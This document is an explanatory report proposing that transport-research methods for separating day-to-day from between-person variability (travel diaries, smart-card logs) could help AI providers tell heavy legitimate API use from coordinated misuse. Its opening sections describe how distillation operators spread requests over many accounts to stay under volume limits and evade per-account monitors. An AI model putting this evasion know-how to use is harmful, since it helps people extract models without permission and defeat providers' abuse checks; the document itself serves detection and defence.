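# Telling heavy use of AI models from coordinated misuse: within-person and between-person variability in usage logs

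## Heavy use, coordinated misuse and what usage logs record

Companies that sell access to AI models log how customers use them and search the logs for abuse. Some abuse comes from a single account, but some comes from one organisation that works through hundreds or thousands of accounts so that none stands out. Abuse is harder to find because many honest customers also use the models heavily and unevenly. Transport researchers have long worked on the related problem of how much of the variation in travel records comes from people changing their habits from day to day and how much comes from lasting differences between people. Applying their method to AI logs is a proposal that still needs testing.

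Two hypothetical accounts each send almost no requests for three weeks, 5,000 on the same Tuesday, and then almost none again. The first belongs to a university researcher who submitted 5,000 test questions at once to score a model. The second is one of 4,000 accounts that a single company controls. The company's accounts take turns sending 5,000 requests each, which gives it 20 million answers for training a rival model. The researcher's account and the company's account look identical on a chart of daily requests, so the provider can only tell them apart by looking at other information in its log or at the other 3,999 accounts.

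### What a request log holds

Both accounts reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests and receive answers without anyone typing into a chat window. The program identifies itself with an API key, a long secret string that works much like a password. The provider's servers add a log entry for each request.

In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a year of such entries from one commercial platform, covering 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users between April 2025 and April 2026. Each entry gives the time, the model, an anonymised user number and the counts of input and output tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually bill by them. OpenAI offers its customers similar figures, with requests and tokens grouped by project, user or API key.

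Providers can see more than this. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes tracing groups of accounts to their owners through network addresses and request metadata. In one case it also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

| Field | What it records | In the trace of Nixon and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the request started and finished | Yes |
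| Account | The login or key that sent it | Yes, anonymised |
| Model | Which model answered | Yes |
| Tokens in and out | Length of the prompt and of the answer | Yes |
| Network address | The internet connection the request came from | No |
| Payment link | The card or billing arrangement behind the account | No |
| Content | The prompt and the answer | No |

The bottom three rows list the data that would best link several accounts to one owner or show what the owner wanted. An outside researcher with the public trace can study the volume and rhythm of use in great detail but cannot check who was responsible for the activity.

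Even the provider may lack the text of prompts and responses. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company's abuse-monitoring logs may contain this text and keep it for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have it left out. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks show only across several interactions, or across accounts that work together, while the safety systems compatible with zero retention had judged each interaction separately. OpenAI was testing a system to look for patterns across related interactions without giving its staff access to the text. A method that needs only times and counts is appealing here because it would work even on logs that leave out the text.

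A request log is a passive log, meaning a record that people produce by using a service rather than by answering a survey. The transport equivalent is the record from a smart card that a passenger taps at a gate. *Examining public transport usage by older adults* describes surveys as costly, and so confined to short periods and small samples, while fare cards record trips automatically and continuously. For *Intrapersonal day-to-day travel variability and duration of household travel surveys*, Li, Houston and colleagues (2018) wrote to 27,275 households in south Los Angeles and got complete seven-day travel logs from 285. Passive logs avoid this problem, but a card reader registers only the card, not who is travelling or why, which researchers can ask about in a travel diary.

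### Accounts, operators and two sorts of heavy use

An account is the login or key under which the provider records requests. The operator is the person or organisation that controls it. A travel diary nearly always belongs to one traveller, but accounts and operators in an AI log often don't match one to one.

One account can represent many people or no particular person. Nixon and colleagues found that most users on their platform sent few requests to a few models, while a small number sent very many requests to a wide range of models. They suspect that these heavy "users" may be automated applications, proxy services that pass on other people's requests, or routers that choose a model for each task. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, users include both the businesses that build on its models and the people who use the resulting products, although all of those people may reach the provider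 through a single API key.

One operator can also hold many accounts. In the public trace, many users of one popular model became active at about the same time in the middle of a month. Nixon and colleagues say one possible explanation is that the accounts are related, perhaps opened to spread traffic and stay under the platform's limits. A burst of publicity for the model might have a similar effect, and the two explanations can't be told apart without addresses or payment details, which the trace lacks.

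Legitimate heavy use means that a customer sends many requests for its own permitted purposes. Providers encourage it. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, finishes most batches within an hour and charges half the normal price. It lists large-scale evaluations, like the researcher's, as a typical use. The same guide advises customers to include identical blocks of text in every request and to send requests steadily, so that the provider can reuse work it has already done. A well-run legitimate job will therefore look repetitive and mechanical. This complicates abuse detection because Anthropic lists high volume in a few areas and highly repetitive structure among the hallmarks of illicit data collection.

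Coordinated misuse is prohibited use that one operator, or several working together, spreads over many accounts. A thief who runs up a bill on one stolen key is misusing the service, but the misuse isn't coordinated. A company with a separate account for each department is one operator with many accounts, but it appears to break no rule. Anthropic forbids customers to coordinate malicious activity across accounts or to open extra accounts to avoid detection. It also bans reselling access without authorisation and using its models' outputs to train another model without permission.

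That last practice is distillation, which means training one model, usually a weaker one, on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In a distillation campaign, people do this with somebody else's model, on a large scale and without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes this as "systematic and unauthorized use" of the model's outputs or reasoning.

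### Why a single volume threshold fails

If a provider adopted the simplest rule and investigated every account that sent more than a certain number of requests a day, most of the accounts it investigated would belong to good customers. A rule that flagged the busiest one per cent of accounts, for example, would flag the provider's largest customers. *ServeGen* (2025), an analysis of production traffic, found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of all requests over 48 hours. On average, each of those 29 sent roughly 740 times as many requests as each of the other clients.

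A daily limit per account that is high enough to spare legitimate heavy users also leaves room for coordinated misuse. Suppose the limit is 10,000 requests and an operator wants a million answers. A thousand accounts sending 100 requests a day each can collect them in ten days, each using only one per cent of its limit. If the provider lowers the limit to 99, the operator can open a few more accounts or wait slightly longer, but a researcher who sends 5,000 test questions in a day is now about fifty times over the limit.

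Real campaigns fit this arithmetic. Anthropic's totals for three of them average about 670 exchanges per account, though some accounts must have sent far more. One full batch from a single honest customer holds about 150 times that average. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports tests in which monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught essentially none of the campaigns spread over many accounts of matched volume.

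The rule still fails when requests are read one by one. In Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to give complete and transparent reasoning, a request any office might make. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) addresses the same difficulty by comparing a whole window of traffic with past benign traffic instead of scoring each query separately.

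Volume limits are still useful because they cap the damage from any one account and force a large operator to find more accounts, each of which costs money, takes effort and may leave a trace. But in practice, providers already use more than a single number. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits that are set per organisation, start low for new customers and rise as usage history builds up. The standard monthly spending cap runs from $500 on one tier to $200,000 on another, so a bill that would stop one customer is a small fraction of another's cap.

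NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a US government advisory, also recommends that AI companies watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and for use out of proportion to the account's subscription. Security Affairs' report on the advisory, *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, adds round-the-clock activity to these signals and cautions that any one of them alone might be harmless. Round-the-clock activity could, for example, come from an honest customer's scheduled program.

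### Two meanings of "unusual"

Each of these rules depends on what a provider would otherwise expect from the account. An account can be unusual compared with its own habits or with other accounts. Transport researchers call the first kind of variation intrapersonal variability, meaning changes in one person's travel from day to day and within a day, and the second interpersonal variability, meaning differences between people. Li and colleagues credit the distinction to Pas, who made it in the 1980s. The plainer terms are within-person and between-person variability, or within-account and between-account variability when the unit is an account.

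A commuter takes the bus to work and back from Monday to Thursday and stays at home on Fridays. Her number of trips varies from day to day between zero and two, which is within-person variability. Her neighbour, a home nurse, rides the bus between patients and makes eight trips every working day. The difference between their averages is between-person variability.

API customers can also show both kinds of variability. A small insurer that uses a model to summarise claims sends about 2,000 requests on a normal weekday, almost none on a Sunday and 9,000 on the Monday after a hailstorm. These swings are within-account variability. A translation company sends 60,000 requests every day, and the difference between its average and the insurer's is between-account variability. Sending 9,000 requests in a day is extraordinary for the insurer but not for customers in general, while the translation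 company always sends far more than most customers.

One day's data can't separate within-person from between-person variability. A person who reports no bus trips on a Tuesday may never take the bus, or may usually take it every day but be at home with a cold. Household travel surveys have mostly covered a single day since the mid-1960s, and Li and colleagues argue that this makes the surveys' estimates imprecise. A provider that ranks accounts by yesterday's requests has much the same problem. With several days of records for each person, researchers can estimate how much of the total variance is within-person and how much is between-person. AI providers have such records for every account that has been active for more than a few days.

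Comparing an account with its own past and comparing it with other accounts ought to suit different kinds of misuse. Someone who steals the insurer's key and runs jobs all night changes the usage pattern of an account with a settled history. An operator with a thousand new accounts has no such history, and can keep each account's usage close to that of honest customers. The usage pattern would probably reveal that operator, if at all, through the accounts' similarity or shared timing, and neither kind of variability measures these directly. So it is not at all obvious that a split devised for travellers helps against coordinated misuse. A provider would need to know which kinds of misuse it helps detect, if any, and how many honest customers it would wrongly flag.

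## Travel diaries: separating day-to-day change from differences between people

One day of records per person is enough to estimate how many trips a population makes, which is the main question behind most travel surveys. If a survey spreads its respondents evenly over the weekdays, one person's busy Tuesday offsets another's quiet one, and the average is accurate. Pas and Sundar (1995) accept this in *Intrapersonal variability in daily urban travel behavior*. But one-day records become a problem when researchers want to know why the records differ.

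A one-day travel survey cannot separate day-to-day change from differences between people, however large its sample. In one hypothetical town, half the residents make four trips every day and the other half never go out. In another, every resident makes four trips one day and none the next, and half of them are out on any given day. The survey gives the same result in both towns, although all the variation is between people in the first and within people in the second.

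Multi-day diaries can tell such towns apart. Residents of Uppsala in Sweden kept one for 35 days in 1971, and residents of Reading in England kept one for a week in 1973. Axhausen's *Mobidrive* (2000) describes a six-week diary that 362 people in two German cities filled in during 1999. Each household received a small payment and a weekly telephone call. Adding a day costs little once someone has agreed to take part. Pas calculated from the Reading diaries that about two consecutive days per person might be the best use of a fixed budget for modelling daily trips.

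People get tired of keeping a long diary. Someone who stops recording short trips looks, in the data, like someone who has started staying at home, which inflates the within-person figure. Pas and Sundar found no significant effect of this kind over three days. Li and colleagues found little sign of it in most of their seven-day Los Angeles logs, but people reported an average of 4.5 Sunday trips when Sunday was the first day of their log and 2.9 when it was the last.

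### Splitting the variation

Suppose three people count their trips for four days.

| Person | Trips on days 1 to 4 | Mean | Between-person part | Within-person part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 5 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| All | | 3 | 24 | 18 |

The grand mean of the twelve counts is 3. The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between each count and 3, which is 42. The between-person part is the same sum with each count replaced by that person's own mean, and it comes to 24. C's mean is 2 above the grand mean, so C contributes 2² on each of four days, or 16. The within-person part is the sum of the squared differences between each count and that person's own mean, and it comes to 18. B's counts are always 2 away from B's mean, so B contributes 16. The two parts add up to the total, 24 + 18 = 42, so 43% of the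 variation is within-person.

In general:

total sum of squares = between-person sum of squares + within-person sum of squares

Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − m)² = J Σᵢ (mᵢ − m)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)²

Here xᵢⱼ is the number of trips person i made on day j, mᵢ is that person's mean, m is the grand mean and J is the number of days. The identity is exact for any set of numbers. Each count's deviation from the grand mean is its deviation from the person's mean plus that mean's deviation from the grand mean. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, but the cross terms cancel when added up because a person's deviations from their own mean sum to zero. With a one-day survey, J is 1 and each person's mean is that day's count, so the within-person part is zero however much people's trips actually vary from day to day.

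A and B have the same mean, but A makes the same number of trips every day while B swings between none and four. A planner who looked only at averages would treat them alike. The pooled figure of 43% doesn't show this difference either. The variance of daily trip counts is 0 for A, 5.3 for B and 0.7 for C, so B accounts for nearly all the within-person variation. Judging whether a day is unusual for a particular person therefore requires that person's own variance as well as the group's.

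### The intraclass correlation

The sums of squares describe only the twelve counts in the table. To estimate how much people in general differ in lasting ways, researchers need to allow for chance. Even three people with identical habits would have slightly different averages over four days, and the between-person sum of squares would include those chance differences.

The correction starts by dividing each sum by the number of independent comparisons behind it. Three means allow two comparisons, so the between-person mean square is 24 ÷ 2 = 12. Four days allow three comparisons for each of three people, so the within-person mean square is 18 ÷ 9 = 2. On average, the between-person mean square equals the within-person variance plus four times the between-person variance, because each mean rests on four days. The estimated between-person variance is therefore (12 − 2) ÷ 4 = 2.5. The intraclass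 correlation is this variance as a share of the total:

2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 2) = 0.56

So lasting differences between people account for an estimated 56% of the variance. This is also the expected correlation between two days' counts from the same person. Three people are far too few for a trustworthy estimate.

The correction barely matters in this example, where the uncorrected between-person share was 57%, but it matters a great deal in a large survey with few days per person. Even if there were no lasting differences between people, about half of the sum of squares in a two-day diary would be between people, and about a fifth in a five-day diary. With many respondents, the within-person share of the sum of squares is roughly (1 − intraclass correlation) × (J − 1) ÷ J, where J is the number of diary days. Diaries of different lengths can therefore give different shares for populations that behave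 identically.

The intraclass correlation also assumes that any two days in a person's record are as alike as any other two. *Intraindividual variability and reliability in a 7-day exercise record* tested this assumption on 165 elementary school teachers who logged their physical activity for a week in each of three years, and found that it did not hold. If Monday resembles Tuesday more than it resembles Sunday, a single correlation is only an average over pairs of days that differ in how similar they are.

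### What lies inside each part

Pas further divided both between-person and within-person variation. Differences between people are explained when lasting characteristics such as age, job or car ownership account for them, and unexplained when they don't. Variation within a person is systematic when it follows the day of the week, and residual otherwise.

Separating day-to-day change from differences between people affects how to judge a forecasting model. A model that predicts a person's trips from age and occupation can't explain why the same person goes out on Monday and stays in on Tuesday. If the intraclass correlation is 0.44, even a perfect account of lasting differences would explain only 44% of the variance in one-day records, so a model that explains 22% explains half of what such a model could. Pas concluded that travel models might be better than their poor fit suggested.

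To measure the second division, researchers usually compute a day effect, a rise or fall on a given day that everyone in the sample shares. They square the distance between each day's average and the grand mean, add up the squares and multiply by the number of people. The day averages in the example are 2, 3⅔, 2⅔ and 3⅔, so the day effect is 6 and the remaining 12 of the 18 within-person units are residual.

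Residual variation can come from regular habits, although it is easily mistaken for randomness. B travels every other day, but in a sample of several hundred people this pattern would barely change the daily averages, so almost all of it would be counted as residual. The same is true if one person shops every Tuesday and another every Thursday. Pas and Sundar decided not to report a day-of-week figure for this reason, because they had only three days of data and estimating each person's weekly pattern takes several consecutive weeks.

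### What the diaries found

*Intrapersonal variability and model goodness-of-fit* (Pas, 1987) used five weekdays of the Reading diaries to split variation in the number of trips per day into within-person and between-person parts. Pas and Sundar summarise the result as about 50% within-person. *An examination of the determinants of day-to-day variability in individuals' urban travel* (Pas and Koppelman, 1987) used 145 people from the same survey and reported variances of 1.95 between people and 2.44 within them. This gives an intraclass correlation of 0.44, so 56% of the variance was within-person.

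Pas and Sundar then repeated the analysis on a different kind of diary, kept in another country 16 years later. In 1989, 282 people aged 16 or over in the Seattle area recorded their travel for three days. Among those whose three days were all weekdays, 38% of the variance in daily trips was within-person. Pas and Sundar thought the shorter diary was probably part of the reason this was lower than in Reading. It may explain nearly all of the difference, because adjusting for the number of days raises the Seattle figure to 57%, almost exactly what Pas and Koppelman had found.

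*Variability in daily activity-travel patterns* (Raux, Ma and Cornelis, 2016) uses week-long diaries collected in Ghent, Belgium, in 2008. The sample is 707 people in the abstract and 717 in the text. The paper compares trips, tours (outings that start and end at home) and the minutes spent each day on activities such as work, shopping and leisure. The last column below applies the adjustment for diary length to each published share.

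| Diary | Days used | Behaviour | Within-person share, sum of squares | Within-person share, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 weekdays | Trips | about 50% | about 62% |
| Seattle | 3 weekdays | Trips | 38% | 57% |
| Seattle | 3 weekdays | Total travel time | 42% | 63% |
| Seattle | 3 weekdays | Travel time per trip | 36% | 54% |
| Ghent | 5 weekdays | Trips | 55% | 69% |
| Ghent | 5 weekdays | Tours | 62% | 77% |
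| Ghent | 5 weekdays | Time per activity | 42% | 52% |
| Ghent | 7 days | Trips | 64% | 75% |
| Ghent | 7 days | Tours | 70% | 81% |
| Ghent | 7 days | Time per activity | 64% | 75% |

The same people in the same week can therefore look fairly steady or very changeable, depending on what the researcher counts. Raux and colleagues suggest that work and childcare fix how much time people spend on each activity but leave them free to arrange their trips differently. Time per activity is the steadiest of the three Ghent measures over five weekdays, but with the weekend included it varies within people as much as trips do, since most people don't work on Sundays. Li and colleagues found that walking, cycling and public transport need longer surveys than car travel, and recommended at least seven days for them.

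After the adjustment, lasting differences between people in trip numbers look weaker at the weekend than from Monday to Friday, which contradicts one of the Ghent conclusions. Raux and colleagues report that differences between people outweigh day-to-day change only at the weekend, when the between-person share reaches 61%. But because the weekend has only two days, that share would be about 50% even if people had no lasting differences. Their sums of squares imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.31 for Monday to Friday and 0.21 for the weekend.

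Their results for the order of activities in a day need even more caution. They first scored how much each of a person's days differed from that person's other days, and then split the variation in those scores. The reported between-person share of over 70% therefore measures how much people differ in changeability, and doesn't show that the daily sequence is the most stable behaviour. For Saturday and Sunday the share is necessarily 100%, because each day is compared only with the other and both get the same score, which leaves no variation within a person.

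In Ghent, the day effect shared across people made up 1.2% of the within-person variation in trips from Monday to Friday and 4.7% over the whole week. For time per activity, it rose from 0.6% to 17% when the weekend was included. Raux and colleagues take the low figures for trips to mean that the days of the week explain very little of a person's variation. That holds for weekly patterns shared by the whole city, but a single week of data can't rule out weekly patterns that differ from person to person.

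Personal characteristics are also a poor guide to how much one person's travel varies from day to day, even though groups differ on average. In Reading, the average within-person variance was 3.38 for people without a job and 2.03 for people with one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Employed married women with children had about twice the variance of those without. But Raux and colleagues found that such characteristics explained little of how much individuals varied, and Li and colleagues found the same in Los Angeles. If AI accounts are similar, knowing that a customer is a university or an insurer won't tell a provider much about how much that customer's use normally varies.

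The Seattle data also show that treating several people as one unit overstates how much each person's behavior varies. In two-person households, 38% of the variation in trips was between households, 17% was between the two members and 45% was within each person. If the diaries had identified only the household, the differences between members would have counted as variation within the unit, and the within-unit share would have been 62% for the same trips. The same problem arises in usage logs when several people share an account.

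### Can other people's days stand in for one's own?

Multi-day diaries are expensive, so some researchers have tried to construct them from one-day surveys. *Missing Typical Weekdays in Travel Surveys* proposes one such method. The idea is attractive to anyone who must judge a person or an account with little history. If people differ from one another on one day in much the same way that one person differs over several days, the variation across a group could be used to predict how much each member varies.

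Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2018) report evidence of such a resemblance in *Multi-day Activity-Travel Pattern Sampling Based on Single-Day Data*. They took five weekdays from the Mobidrive diaries of 50 workers who travelled by car and wrote each day from 6 a.m. to midnight as a string of 180 letters, one for every six minutes (H for home, W for work, T for travel and so on). The distance between two days is the smallest number of edits that turns one string into the other. A substitution counts as two edits, so the distance can't exceed 360.

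To measure differences between people, the researchers found the most typical single day in the sample, an ordinary day of going to work and coming home, and calculated each worker's distance from it. To measure differences within a person, they found each worker's most typical day and added up the distances of the other four days from it. After rescaling, the two sets of 50 values had similar distributions. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, gave a p-value of 0.96, which is no evidence that the distributions differed.

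That is weaker support than it sounds. With 50 values on each side, the curves would have to be about 27 percentage points apart somewhere for the test to find a difference at the usual 5% level. The gap implied by the p-value is about ten points, which is fairly close, but the test also assumes two independent samples, and both sets of values come from the same 50 people. Repeating the test on random subsets of those people, as Zhang and colleagues did, adds no new evidence.

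The match between the curves also partly results from the rescaling. Zhang and colleagues divided the between-person distances by 360, their maximum. They divided the within-person totals by 1,080, although those could reach 1,440 (four days at 360 each). Dividing by 1,440 would have made every within-person value a quarter lower and put the curves farther apart. The curves may have similar shapes, but taken at face value, the match means that a worker's other days differ from his or her typical day by only about three-quarters as much as workers differ from the typical worker.

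The sample also favoured the method. Car-using workers mostly go to work and come home on weekdays, so one person's days and different people's days all vary around the same pattern. In the first of the two imaginary towns, where half the people always travel and half never do, the method would predict a lot of day-to-day change even though nobody's travel changes from day to day.

Most importantly, we can learn little about any one person from a resemblance between two distributions. Across the 50 workers, the correlation between how unusual someone's single day was and how much that person varied over the week was 0.365, so one accounts for about 13% of the variance in the other. Among the 23 workers with middling variability, the correlation was slightly negative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the steady people from a single day's data. Similarly, a provider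 might use the spread across similar accounts to estimate a plausible range for the group, but can't tell from it whether an account opened yesterday will behave like A or like B.

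## Smart cards: measuring variability in passively logged journeys

Fare cards can record travel for many months, rather than the days or weeks a diary covers. *Measuring transit use variability with smart-card data* (Morency, Trépanier and Agard, 2007) covers 277 consecutive days of bus travel in Gatineau, a Canadian city of 240,000 people. *Analyzing Transit User Behavior with 51 Weeks of Smart Card Data* (Deschaintres, Morency and Trépanier, 2019) covers nearly a year of transit use in Montréal. *Investigating day-to-day variability of transit usage on a multimonth scale* (Egu and Bonnel, 2020) follows riders in Lyon for 181 days. In Shizuoka, Japan, researchers linked 52 weeks of card taps to an anonymous register of cardholders' ages and genders.

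### What a tap leaves out

When a passenger boards a bus in Gatineau, the card reader stores the card number, fare type, date, time, route, direction and stop. Passengers don't tap when they leave, so the log doesn't show where they got off. It also lacks the purpose of the trip and any journey by car, by bicycle or on foot, which a diary would include. Montréal's bus records include the vehicle and line but not the stop. In Shizuoka, passengers also tap when they get off.

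Passengers in Lyon tap their smart cards only when they board. Bonnel's *Benefits of Cellular Telecommunication and Smart Card Data for Travel Behaviour Analysis* describes the usual way of estimating where they get off. Researchers assume that riders got off near where they next boarded, and that the last trip of the day ended near the first stop. With a maximum walk of 600 metres, this method estimated an exit for 81% of cases. Because it assumes that people end the day where they began it, the estimated exits can make travel look more regular than it was.

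One trip can include several taps, because people change buses. In Lyon, researchers treated two boardings within 60 minutes on different routes as one trip. The limit in Shizuoka was 30 minutes, because a local survey had found that more than 94% of transfers took less than that. With either limit, someone who gets off, buys bread and catches another bus in time is recorded as making one trip instead of two.

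Some journeys leave no usable record. Paper tickets make up a little over 20% of validations in Lyon and all carry the same number in the database, while about 21% of trips are missing because passengers evaded the fare or didn't tap. In the card data, 50% of riders made two trips a day and 18% made only one, compared with 67% and 12% in a household survey of the same area. Some of the single trips must be real, since some people take the bus into town and get a lift home. But a rider who often fails to tap on the way back will look more changeable than they are.

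The researchers also chose which cards to study:

| City | Period | Cards analysed | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatineau | 277 days | 7,118 | Used both before 10 January and after 1 October |
| Montréal | 51 weeks | about 200,000 | Only one type of fare product in 12 months |
| Lyon | 181 days | 18,186 | From a random 40,000: over 10 travel days, no break longer than 30 days |
| Shizuoka | 52 weeks | 37,649 | Travel on many days spread over the year; age and gender known |

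The Gatineau sample is about a quarter of the cards in the database. Shizuoka's frequent riders were 19% of all users but made more than 69% of the trips. These samples make sense for studying habits, but the results mostly describe established riders and offer little guidance on new cards or new AI accounts.

### Grouping riders with similar profiles

Most smart-card studies describe differences between people by clustering, which means grouping similar records. *Assessing the Evolution of Transit User Behavior from Smart Card Data* (Viallard, Trépanier and Morency, 2019) uses a simple version. It represents each card's week as seven daily trip counts and groups the weeks with the k-means algorithm.

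| Card | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a researcher asks for two groups and starts with D and F as their centres. The squared differences between E and D add up to 4, and those between E and F to 24, so E joins D. G joins F because its squared differences add up to 2 from F and 30 from D. Each centre then moves to the average of its group, which is (2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0) for the weekday riders and (0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2.5) for the weekend riders. The algorithm compares every card with the new centres and repeats the process until no card changes group. In this example, no card changes group after the centres first move. With thousands of cards it takes more rounds, and a poor choice of starting centres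 can produce a worse grouping.

In Gatineau, Morency and colleagues clustered days instead of weeks. They wrote each card's day as a row of 24 hourly entries and measured the distance between two days as the share of hours that differed. They grouped the days into four clusters separately for each of five card classes. Among adults with ordinary passes, 37% of the days fell in a cluster with boardings at about 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. The distance measure ignores how far apart boardings are in time, so boarding at 7 a.m. is as far from boarding at 8 a.m. as from boarding at 11 p.m.

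Egu and Bonnel recorded even less, only whether a card was used on each of the 181 days. The distance between two cards is the share of days on which only one was used. If two commuters' travel days differ only because one took ten working days off, their cards are 10 ÷ 181, or about 0.06, apart. Days on which neither card was used count as agreement, which makes sense because never travelling on Sundays is a habit too. Hierarchical clustering then joins the most similar cards into groups, and those groups into larger ones.

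Before the detailed analysis, the study divided its 40,000 cards by number of travel days and longest break between them. Cards with ten travel days or fewer made up 14% of the sample and 1% of the trips. Cards with more travel days but a break of over 30 days made up 41% of the sample and 30% of the trips. The remaining 45%, the consistent users, made 69% of the trips.

The consistent users fell into six clusters with different travel patterns. The largest, about a quarter of these users, travelled on most working days, mainly at peak hours, and seldom at weekends. Another cluster travelled on much the same working days but nearly stopped during school holidays. A third cluster used the network on 86% of weekdays and more than half of Sundays, holidays included, and made 2.7 trips on an average travel day. The sixth cluster travelled on fewer than 30% of days but never stopped for long.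 Use can therefore be steady without being heavy, and a provider that measured only volume would miss the steadiness of the sixth cluster.

In Shizuoka, the researchers counted each rider's trips in six time slots on each day of the week and found five groups. Office-hours commuters were the largest, at 40% of frequent riders. Another 20% travelled around school hours, 9% left before 7 a.m., and 3% travelled late in the evening and often at weekends. The remaining 27% had no distinct working days or departure times and included most of the older riders. The groups scored 0.42 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, so many riders must have fallen between groups.

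Clusters describe how riders differ from one another, but not how large those differences are compared with each rider's day-to-day variation. K-means also divides riders into as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not the city has that many distinct types of rider. A profile averaged over a year hides changes during that year.

### Comparing one rider's days

Once a researcher has sorted days into clusters, the simplest measure of within-person regularity is how often a card's days fall in the same cluster. Morency and colleagues found that half the cards valid on Gatineau's interzone routes, which mainly serve commuters, had at least about 93% of their travel in a single cluster. For senior cards, the figure was 64%.

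With four clusters, every card must have at least 25% of its days in its most common one, but the cluster sizes give a better baseline for those percentages. The largest interzone cluster held 64% of all interzone days, so a card whose days were drawn at random from the whole class would also have about 64% of them there. The typical interzone card had 93% of its days in its most common cluster, far more than a random draw would give. The largest senior cluster held 62% of senior days, so the typical senior card, at 64%, was hardly different from a random draw.

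Location gives a similar ranking. Over the ten months, the average interzone card boarded at 15.7 different stops, the average senior card at 37.3 and the average student card at 40.1. The two most-used stops accounted for 78% of boardings on interzone cards but less than half on senior and student cards. Even so, all classes kept adding stops, at an average of about 0.6 a week, so boarding at a new stop is ordinary even on a card with months of history.

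Egu and Bonnel wanted a direct comparison of one rider's days. They complained that smart-card researchers relied mostly on clustering and that none had explicitly measured day-to-day within-person variability. They adapted a formula that Huff and Hanson had devised for travel diaries in the 1980s:

S = [1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ(c) − pⱼ(c)|] × nᵢ ÷ nⱼ

Here c is a kind of trip, defined by one of seven time slots and one of 82 starting zones. pᵢ(c) is the share of day i's trips that are of kind c, and the sum runs over all kinds. nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of trips on the two days, and the smaller is the numerator. The result is 1 when the two days have the same number of trips of each kind, and 0 when they share no kind of trip.

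Suppose a rider leaves home at 8 a.m. and work at 5 p.m. on Monday. On Tuesday she does the same but also takes a bus home from the cinema at 10 p.m. The three trips' shares of the day's total are ½, ½ and 0 on Monday and ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓ on Tuesday. The differences add up to ⅔, and half of that is ⅓, so the bracket is 1 − ⅓ = ⅔. Multiplying by 2 ÷ 3 to account for the extra trip gives a similarity of 4/9, or about 0.44.

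The time slots can exaggerate small changes. One slot ends at 7 a.m., so if the same rider left home at 7.05 on Wednesday and 6.55 on Thursday, and the return trips matched, the similarity would be 0.5 instead of 1. *Analyzing year-to-year changes in public transport passenger behaviour using smart card data* instead groups passengers with a Gaussian mixture model, which can treat time as continuous. Tao, Rowe and Shan (2024), in *Unveiling the influence of behavioural, built environment and socio-economic features*, use the distances in time and space between each person's trips. They applied this to 14.2 million peak-hour bus trips taken in Beijing in one month, but the 2.55 million riders averaged fewer than six trips each.

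For Lyon's consistent users, the average similarity was 0.36 between two Tuesdays, 0.33 between two Mondays, 0.27 between a Monday and a Friday, and 0.18 between two Saturdays or two Sundays. It was only 0.08 between a weekday and a Sunday.

An average of 0.36 looks low for riders the researchers had selected for consistency, but it needs to be compared with the similarity between two different riders' Tuesdays. The grid allows 574 kinds of trip (7 × 82), so strangers' trips should rarely match, and a rider's own days are probably much more alike than two strangers' days. The formula is undefined for two days without trips, and it treats a day with trips as wholly unlike a day without them. Unlike the distance used for clustering, it therefore doesn't count regularly staying at home as consistent behavior.

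The Lyon figures also point to weekly habits that differ from person to person, which Pas and Sundar's three-day diaries were too short to show. A rider's Tuesdays resemble one another more than they resemble the same rider's Wednesdays (0.36 against 0.29). Across all riders, Lyon's working days are much alike, with similar numbers of trips, starting times and places, so most of this gap must come from individual habits.

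### Comparing weeks

If somebody works from Monday to Thursday, comparing Thursday with Friday reveals a large change every week. Comparing whole weeks reveals none.

The Shizuoka researchers compared weeks by turning them into text. An algorithm grouped each rider's recurring trips, those between the same two areas at about the same time of day, and numbered each group. Trips that fitted no group became 0, and a day without travel became "n". An ordinary commuting day might read "1,2". The distance between two days is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, except that a substitution counts as one edit instead of two. Turning "1,2" into "1,3" takes one edit, and turning it into "1,0,2", a commute with an unusual trip in the middle, takes two because the added 0 and comma each count. For each pair of weeks, the researchers compared Monday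 with Monday and so on, then added up the seven distances. They averaged these totals over all 1,326 pairs.

By this measure, women's weeks varied more than men's. Riders aged 70 or over varied most, followed by those aged 65 to 69 and then those aged 18 to 24. With nearly 38,000 people in the sample, all these differences were statistically significant, but they are little help in predicting how much an individual's weeks vary. Going by the published sums of squares, age accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores and gender for 1.5%. Travel-diary research had already suggested that personal characteristics are a poor guide to how much someone's travel varies.

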